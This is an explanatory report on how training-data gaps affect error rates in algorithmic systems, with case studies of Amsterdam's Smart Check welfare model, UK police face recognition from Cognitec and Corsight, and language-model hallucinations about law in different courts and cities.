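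For a new model, the city planned to use only the results of random checks from the previous five years, so that biases in its other methods would not carry over. This would have lowered the share of violations to the true rate and raised the share of young people to about 7 per cent, but it would also have left fewer records. With 3,000 random checks, for instance, the data would have included about 208 people under 27, about 44 of them with a violation if their rate was average.

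A model trained on random checks can still learn chance patterns that don't hold for the next group of recipients, so the Gemeente Rotterdam assessment went too far in claiming that such a model is by definition more effective than random checking.

The city also planned to drop any input whose correlation with a protected trait, such as gender or origin, was 0.3 or more. But many inputs with weaker correlations can together reveal the trait. In 2023 the city paused the project and then abandoned it because, according to the register, it could not rule out a link between the inputs and people's nationality or origin. Random samples would have fixed the gap in the data, but the city still could not have ruled out such a link.

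### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications, a job caseworkers did by hand. When a caseworker found something odd, an investigator took over and could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

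Smart Check had only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than 50 per cent of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population.

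Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam compared each score with a fixed threshold, so it mattered whether the scores were at the right level.

### What a score of 0.56 means

The error can be corrected with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The formula is

correct odds = odds from the score × (real odds ÷ training odds)

If half the training cases were worth investigating but only 7 per cent of real cases are, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9 per cent. The score gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The training odds were 1 and the real odds are 7/93, or 0.075, so the correct odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, which is a probability of 0.096/1.096. A caseworker who took the score to mean that a case was more likely than not to be worth investigating would be wrong about ten times in eleven.

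The 7 per cent is the rate at which caseworkers flagged people. Nobody knows the true share of applications worth investigating, because caseworkers flag some people needlessly and miss others. The Participation Council, a body of welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city, estimated that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but a case can be worth investigating without being fraud. The table shows how much the true rate matters, assuming the training set was split half and half.

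| True share worth investigating | Probability at a score of 0.56 | Score that would mean 56 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 0.98 |
| 7% | 9% | 0.94 |
| 15% | 18% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 56% | 0.56 |

At any plausible rate, the threshold was far lower than it looked. A city might still choose to investigate people with a 9 per cent chance of a problem, but it should know the chance is that low when it decides.

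The formula assumes that the scores were correct for the training data and that only the proportions differ, so the cases not worth investigating in the training data must resemble those in the real caseload. In Amsterdam they probably didn't, because everyone in the training data had already seemed suspicious enough to investigate, whereas most new applicants have ordinary files. If the model gave ordinary files low scores, a score of 0.56 would mean more than 9 per cent. But the training data contained no such files, so the model might also have given some of them high scores for no good reason. The 9 per cent therefore shows the size of the problem and is not an estimate of Smart Check's actual accuracy.

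### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number in the group. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, with the false positive rate for comparison.

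| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. However, flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, so on this second measure the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

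The two false positive measures are consistent only if about 47 per cent of the Dutch test cases and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch test cases were worth investigating. The test cases were therefore about as unrepresentative as the training data. This mix affects the fairness result as well as the threshold. If only 7 per cent of each group had been worth investigating and the false positive rates had stayed the same, the model would have wrongly flagged 24 per cent of Dutch and 41 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, a difference of 17 percentage points instead of 4.

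The city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This may help explain the model's bias. Suppose that 5 in every 100 applicants have a real problem, whatever their nationality, and that caseworkers find them all by sending 12 of every 100 Dutch applicants to an investigator, but only 8 of every 100 others. In the resulting records, 42 per cent of the Dutch cases and 63 per cent of the others were worth investigating. A model trained on these records would learn to rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier, because caseworkers had sent more Dutch applicants to an investigator needlessly. The same reasoning would apply to men and women. This is only a conjecture, but it gives the right direction of bias for both traits, and the percentages are close to those in the test.

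The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the model was less likely to give high scores for facts associated with a foreign nationality. But the reweighting was meant to reduce the difference between the groups, and it did not lower the overall share of problem cases from half to a realistic level.

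On the applications from the first test, the new model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive traits.

The change also widened the gap between the two nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong. If groups differ in how many cases are worth investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all such measures at once. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and they did even worse after the change. The city told Pulitzer Center that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally,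 had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. An employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, and a person made the final decision on the benefit.

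The bias had now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking cases that needed investigating. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

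Lighthouse Reports cautions that the decline in performance is "difficult to attribute". The excess of flags is the part most clearly linked to the training data. Wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, as one would expect if a model learned from data with too many problem cases and kept its threshold. The investigators think the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have made the model better at ranking applications.

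The change in bias is harder to explain. Reweighting lowered the scores of non-Western applicants, but overcorrection seems an unlikely cause because the reweighted model had already produced nearly equal results for nationality on the earlier applications. The bias also reversed for gender, which the city had not corrected for. Something other than the model must have changed between the two tests. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021, or the staff may have judged more or less strictly which cases were worth investigating.

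Chance may also have contributed to the difference between men and women. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women, a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. If the shares were 18 and 22 per cent, the difference would arise by chance about one time in twenty. In both examples, the women's rate is 22 per cent higher than the men's, which matches the reported figure.

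The evidence also has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The tests could not reproduce the original split between training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from the city's own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

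According to Lighthouse Reports, the city also did not compare the model directly with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced their screening. Pulitzer Center, however, says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of tests. The city instead went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

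## Do training gaps explain the unequal errors of police face recognition?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam trained their models on records of people much like those the models later scored. Developers of face recognition, by contrast, usually train it on photographs from the internet, often of celebrities, and the police then use it to search photographs of people they have arrested. Either the training data or the police database can have too many or too few people from some groups, and imbalances in the two cause errors in different ways.

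### How a face search works

Suppose detectives have a CCTV picture of a burglar. The software finds the face, and a neural network turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The software compares this vector with those it has already made from every photograph in the police database, and gives each pair a similarity score. With a threshold of 0.8, it returns the people whose photographs score 0.8 or more, and officers look through these candidates. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a match, and different companies' scores are not comparable.

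Developers train the network on pairs of photographs with known identities, adjusting it to raise the score when a pair shows one person and lower it when a pair shows two. The network learns which features tell people apart, so it can also compare faces that were not in its training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an extreme example of how a gap in that data could do harm. A network trained on pictures of only one Black person would probably link dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another. It could then give high scores to pairs of photographs showing two different Black people.

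The standard measure of such errors is the false positive identification rate. Testers search for people who are not in the database, so any candidate is wrong. The rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate.

The rate also depends on who is in the database, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), by the US standards agency NIST, which tests many companies' software, gives the example of a database with photographs of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and never confuses a man with a woman. A search for a woman who is not in the database produces 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man who is not in it produces 0.008. The false positive identification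 rate is about 18 per cent for women and 0.8 per cent for men, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

If the software instead made one error per million comparisons for both sexes, the rate would be about 2 per cent for women and 8 per cent for men. The difference would then come only from the make-up of the database.

### The test of the Police National Database

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The German company Cognitec supplies the software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested it and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published in December.

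The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database had roughly 30,000 photographs of each sex from each of three ethnic groups. The table gives the false positive identification rate in 3,914 searches where the volunteer was not in the database. The last column shows how often the software found the right person in another 3,513 searches, where the volunteer was in the database.

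| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one white volunteer had produced all of that group's false matches. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap as a whole. Rates also varied widely within groups. At this threshold, the rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women.

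The laboratory did not investigate the cause, but its test makes two common explanations, an unbalanced database and poor photographs, unlikely. The database held equal numbers from each ethnic group, so Black volunteers were not compared with more photographs of Black people than white volunteers were with photographs of white people. The photographs were also generally good. Most of the gap must therefore come from the software itself.

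A strict threshold of 0.9 removed the false matches but made the miss rate unequal across racial groups. The software found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 per cent of the white ones and 87 per cent of the Black ones.

False matches are probably more common in real searches, because the national database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If false matches rise in proportion, the overall rate at a threshold of 0.85 would increase from 0.2 per cent in the test to roughly 20 per cent. NIST warns that some search software does not follow this pattern.

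A false match mainly affects the person in the database, whom the police may then investigate. Most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture, so each group's share of false matches also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The National Physical Laboratory calculated these shares for the top candidates in searches for people who are not in the database, assuming the pictures had the same demographic mix as arrests. White men, who make up 69 per cent of those arrests, would be 29 per cent of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. Asian men make up 7 per cent of the arrests but would be 27 per cent of the wrong candidates. With no threshold, when every search returns someone, white men would be 47 per cent and Asian men 19 per cent. A threshold reduces the number of false matches for every group, but the remaining ones are further out of proportion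 to arrests.

### How police reversed a stricter threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council's documents show that the change also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

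These figures count right and wrong candidates together, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of correct matches. But a blurred CCTV picture may get a low score even when it shows the right person, so the loss in real searches may have been larger.

The Home Office and the council would not tell the journalists which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office wrote that at the police's setting the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large. The Home Office said these gaps arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

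It also pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every candidate, and that it had bought a replacement from IDEMIA. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new software can be set so that it is accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between groups. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before.

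### The evidence for a training-data gap

The best evidence that training data cause these unequal errors comes from comparing software made in different countries. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST on 18 million US government photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good photographs, the rates were generally lowest for eastern Europeans and highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians. But some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asians.

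The algorithms processed the same photographs, so neither picture quality nor the make-up of the database explains this reversal. The developers must have built their algorithms differently, and those in China probably trained on more East Asian faces. But Grother and colleagues did not examine anyone's training data. In NIST's announcement, Grother said the study had not explored causes but called the result "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data.

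In a 2025 explanation, NIST went further and blamed the gaps in false positives on developers who neither train on diverse data nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates. These are separate causes, because a developer with balanced data might still never check whether the rates are equal. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states only that under-representation in training data can produce such gaps. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, since neither document describes an experiment that varied the training data.

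*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, though people often cite it as evidence of bias in face recognition. It found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, one of the companies tested, then broadened its training data and changed its classifier. In a follow-up test a year later, its error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2 per cent. Because Microsoft made both changes, the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

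Cognitec's improvement is equally hard to interpret. The UK police were using a 2020 version of its software, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most false matches, fell from 1.9 per cent with a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5 per cent with one from 2024. But Cognitec has also replaced the part of its software that finds the face in a picture, and it has not shown how much of the gain came from new training data.

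Even the best software has unequal error rates. Among the ten most accurate algorithms in NIST's tests, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It was also 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Some of these differences may be measurement error. If clerks in one country more often attach the wrong name to a visa photograph, more correct matches will be counted as false. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face-recognition company, told the federation that racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5 in practice.

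Balancing a training set also takes more than including equal numbers of faces from each group. The dataset BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces are consistently larger in the pictures. The experiments on group shares also showed that adding records helps some groups much more than others.

To settle the question for the UK police's software, someone would have to examine or change Cognitec's training data. Companies generally don't disclose such data, so outsiders cannot check whether Black women were scarce in it.

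### The Essex pause

In Essex, the suggested cause of the unequal errors was the opposite of the usual one. The county's police use live face recognition software from a different company, Corsight, to compare people passing a camera van with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. In February 2025, Cambridge researchers tested it by having 188 actors walk past the cameras. It recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, Biometric Update reported, and it recognised Black people more often than others. The force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) says that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the list walked past, the software would recognise about 10 more of the Black people.

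Essex Police paused its cameras on 26 August 2025 after three false alerts in nine days. The assessment also lists a pause among the responses to the Cambridge result. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth give "overtraining" on Black faces as a possible reason for the difference, but they don't name a source for the idea.

The software recognised more of the Black people on the list, but four of the six people it misidentified in the study were also Black, although only one participant in four was. A result at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Extra training on Black faces could explain the additional correct matches, but it should also have made Black strangers easier to tell apart. Both results would follow if the software gave higher scores to all pairs of Black faces, whether or not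 they showed the same person. Too little training on Black faces, the usual explanation, could cause this.

Six errors are too few to decide between these explanations, and other evidence doesn't fit either explanation well. The force's assessment reports that the Cambridge study found no disparity in false matches, and that an earlier Corsight algorithm had similar false match rates for Black and white people in a 2022 NIST test.

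A second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), found a weaker pattern. At the threshold that Essex used, the software recognised 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of white men, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between settings was slightly larger, as the software recognised 93 per cent of people in videos from Piccadilly Circus and 84 per cent in videos shot on Oxford Street on another day.

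Picture quality also contributed to the false alerts on the streets of Essex. By February 2026, the cameras had scanned about 2.6 million faces and raised 350 correct alerts and four false ones. The force traced one false alert to a thumbnail picture on the watchlist, and another involved a picture so small that the system should have rejected it. Corsight has since changed the algorithm to reduce the difference in correct matches, and the force has tightened its limits on picture size. By March 2026, the force was confident that it could use the cameras again.

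### Wrongful arrests

According to the Federation of American Scientists, at least nine wrongful arrests after false face matches had been documented in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Poor pictures and poor police work contributed to some of them. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a partly hidden face under a hood, then arrested him without corroborating evidence. A picture like that might have produced a false match even if the training data had been perfectly balanced.

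In January 2026, soon after the test of the national database, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that software had matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and says the man in the footage looks ten years younger than him.

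The newspaper Eastern Eye reports that the software was Cognitec's. In the laboratory's test, the same product produced false matches for 5.3 per cent of Asian men and no white men at a threshold of 0.8. The gap may therefore have contributed to the arrest. But nobody has published the score or threshold in his case, and even unbiased software searching 19 million photographs will sometimes find a stranger who looks similar.

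Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, puts much of the blame on the police. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police Facial Recognition Technology*, Gould (2026) argues that officers treated the match as a fact and ignored warning signs such as the distance and Choudhury's lack of convictions. Gould has an interest in blaming the police, since the claim is against them, but Home Office rules do require officers to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

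Police had wrongly arrested Choudhury in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out, and had kept his photograph in the database, Slavin reported for the website LADbible. If they had deleted it, the search could not have returned him.

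## Why do language models get some courts and countries wrong more often?

Like companies that sell face recognition, the makers of the best-known large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rarely disclose their training data. Many people, with and without legal training, use these models to find out what the law is. The models are trained on an enormous collection of texts to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in each stretch of text. That collection contains far more text about some courts and countries than others.

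Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit after the lease ends. In California the limit is 21 days. That number probably appears in many leases, leaflets and forum posts in the model's training data, so the model gives "21" a high probability when the question mentions California. Now suppose an island state has a limit of 17 days, and its tenancy law exists only in print. The model has still learned how sentences about deposits are usually worded. It spreads its probability over numbers that are common elsewhere, such as 14, 21 and 30, and writes one of them in a sentence as fluent as its answer about California.

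Researchers call such an error a hallucination, but they define the word differently. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes answers that conflict with the user's prompt, the training data or the facts of the world. It studies the third kind, so it defines a legal hallucination as a statement that does not match the actual law. A model can therefore hallucinate by accurately repeating training data that describe a law parliament has since repealed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) would also count a claim that cites a real source if the source does not support the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

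### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked a model's hallucination rate to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Both papers concern arbitrary facts, such as the date of a court decision, which nobody can work out from other facts.

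Suppose the training data contain ten statements, each giving the day and month on which a court decided a case. Four are about case A, three about case B, and one each about cases C, D and E. If one statement is removed at random, there is a three in ten chance that it was about C, D or E, so that its case does not appear in the other nine. A new statement from the same source therefore has roughly a 30 per cent chance of being about a case that is not in the data. This method, which estimates the chance of an unseen case from the share of statements whose case appears only once, goes back to Alan Turing.

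For an unmentioned case the model has nothing to go on, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. If users ask about cases as often as the texts mention them, and the model always gives a date, it will be wrong on about 30 per cent of their questions. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate is at least

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements, s is the share of them about facts that appear once, and w is the number of wrong answers for each question. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often those answers occur in real text. With only ten statements, the correction for chance is so large that the formula gives no useful minimum. With 100 million statements, a fifth of them about facts that appear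 once, and δ at zero, the minimum is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no false statements, that each question has one right answer that follows no pattern, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. It applies to the base model, meaning the model after training on text but before developers adjust its behaviour. At that stage δ is usually small, because if the model were badly calibrated in this way, just rescaling its probabilities could improve its predictions.

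Section numbers, dates and file numbers are close to arbitrary facts. Legal rules are less arbitrary, since anyone who knows forty deposit laws can guess that the next one sets a limit in weeks rather than years. Kalai and Vempala also point out that their argument gives no reason to expect a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training data. They expected most references to books and articles to be repeated in this way, and a much-cited Supreme Court case must be too. If a model gets the details of such a case wrong, there must be another cause, such as the model being too small to store them all.

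A model can get below the minimum error rate by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a list of questions with answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because real text contains that reply far less often. Developers can train a model to abstain more after the first stage of training, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose a stated penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, a model that is 80 per cent sure should abstain, because answering would earn it an average of 0.8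 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory by changing how often facts appeared in the training data. Its simplest models learned from 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They then produced new statements, choosing each item based only on the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. In language models trained further on short biographies, errors also rose with the share of facts seen once. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples cut errors by up to 40 per cent, because it made the models more confident about their training data. Since the experiments controlled how often facts appeared, they show that rarity can itself cause errors,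 but not how much of a chatbot's trouble with a particular court comes from rarity.

### From the Supreme Court to the district courts

Dahl and colleagues ran the first large test on American case law. The models they tested are long out of date, but the study remains the most detailed on differences between courts. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal system: the district courts, where cases begin, the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court. They asked the models questions such as who wrote the opinion, or whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. The share of false answers ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2.

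In an early version of their paper, which did not yet include GPT-4, Dahl and colleagues found that ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 all did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the Second, which includes New York, and the Federal Circuit, which handles patents. They tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country. Among Supreme Court cases, the models erred less often on those more central to the citation network. For ChatGPT 3.5 and PaLM 2, the error rate fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases.

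The questions account for some of the difference between court levels. One question asked which court had decided a case, and the citation in the question revealed the court's level. There is only one Supreme Court, but there are 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts. A random guess would therefore be right every time for the Supreme Court, 8 per cent of the time for the courts of appeals and 1 per cent of the time for the district courts. Dahl and colleagues found the same order across their other tasks, so the number of options can't explain all of the difference.

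Errors were most common on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. One likely reason for the errors on the newest cases is the training cut-off, the date on which a model's training data end. The data can't include rulings issued after that date, and they contain little about rulings issued shortly before it, because judges and commentators had not had much time to discuss them.

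Old text can outweigh new text even when the training data include both. If a state shortened its deadline for returning deposits from 30 days to 14 days six months before the cut-off, the data might contain 5,000 texts with the old figure and 50 with the new one. This is concept drift within a single training set, and a later cut-off would help only gradually, as texts with the new figure accumulated.

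### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 posts about practical problems from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice as short scenarios, leaving out local terms so that the questions would make sense in every country being compared. There were 25 scenarios each on housing, employment and family law, and 25 on crime and traffic. They gave every scenario to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

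The models had to answer each question, name a specific provision and summarise it. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept the most common reply, which gave them 900 replies. Two lawyers on the team looked up the provisions and judged whether the summaries were accurate. The table gives the share of replies with an error.

| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
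| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| All subjects | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All subjects, major errors only | 24% | 37% | 46% |

Many errors were small. In one reply about Los Angeles, the model gave the correct 21 days for returning a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. Counting only major errors widens the gap, making the rate in Sydney nearly twice that in Los Angeles. The difference between places is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

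About a tenth of the replies, mostly from Gemini, cited no law, and the study counted these as free of error. Without them, the error rates would be 50 per cent for Los Angeles, 61 for London and 68 for Sydney, so the cities rank in the same order either way.

The replies also varied more when the model was wrong. Across the three models, the number of identical replies out of ten had a strong negative correlation with the error rate (−0.89). This is consistent with the models choosing between several plausible provisions. As a rough check, users can ask the same question several times and distrust an answer that keeps changing.

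### Is missing text the cause?

The study's best clue comes from its Australian results. Employment law in Sydney is mainly federal and applies nationwide, while tenancy law is set by the state of New South Wales, which has about 8 million people. The models made errors in 39 per cent of the 33 replies that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act.

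The error rate was higher for housing questions than for employment questions by 12 percentage points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. Because housing questions were harder everywhere, part of the Sydney gap has nothing to do with Australia, but it is still 25 points wider than in Los Angeles. A shortage of text on New South Wales tenancy law would explain the extra 25 points well. However, each error rate is based on only 75 replies, so chance could move that figure by more than 20 points either way.

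Curran and colleagues did not try to establish the cause and had no access to the training data, but they suggest that smaller jurisdictions have fewer texts online. Population can't be the whole explanation, because the models did worse on London even though English law covers about 60 million people and California law about 39 million.

The organisation of the law may matter too. For Los Angeles, the models cited 37 different laws, and most citations were to four large Californian codes. For London, they cited 78. A model that must find one rule among many scattered statutes has more chances to pick the wrong one, however much training text it had on each. The problems were also taken from a forum whose posts used American terms such as "DMV", the office that issues driving licences, and removing those terms may not have removed the problems' American character.

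Comparing a model's error rates across courts can't show whether it does worse on some cases because it lacks the text or because the questions are harder. A famous Supreme Court case from the 1960s has thousands of discussions online, but it also has a settled meaning and, often, a simple outcome. A district court ruling from last year may have a complicated procedure and no commentary, so a model could do worse on it for either reason.

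Models sometimes answer for the wrong country even when their training data includes enough text about the right one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the language of a question affects which country's institutions a model assumes. Someone in Texas who asks about a deposit in Spanish might get the rule for Spain, even if the model has learned the Texas rule. The study of three cities avoided this problem by naming the city in every question.

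### Newer models

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default ChatGPT models. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

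Rarity alone doesn't explain the errors. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had been cited a median of over 500 times, while GPT-4o cited cases with a median as low as 105 and still made far fewer errors. Something about the models themselves must have changed, such as what they could store or how readily they guessed. The study doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o model. All these error rates are minimums because the study could not count real cases cited for points they do not support.

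In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested directly whether models guess. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the earlier case's holding (the legal point it decided) left blank. The model had to choose the right holding from five options or reply that none fitted. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding in 38 per cent of these questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81 per cent. These are cheap models, run at their lowest reasoning settings, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

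Demir also tested how much the models relied on having seen the cases in training. Given only a case's citation, the strongest models chose the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Yet hiding the names and citations in the passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Familiarity with a case therefore seems to matter much less when the model has a helpful passage than when it must answer from memory.

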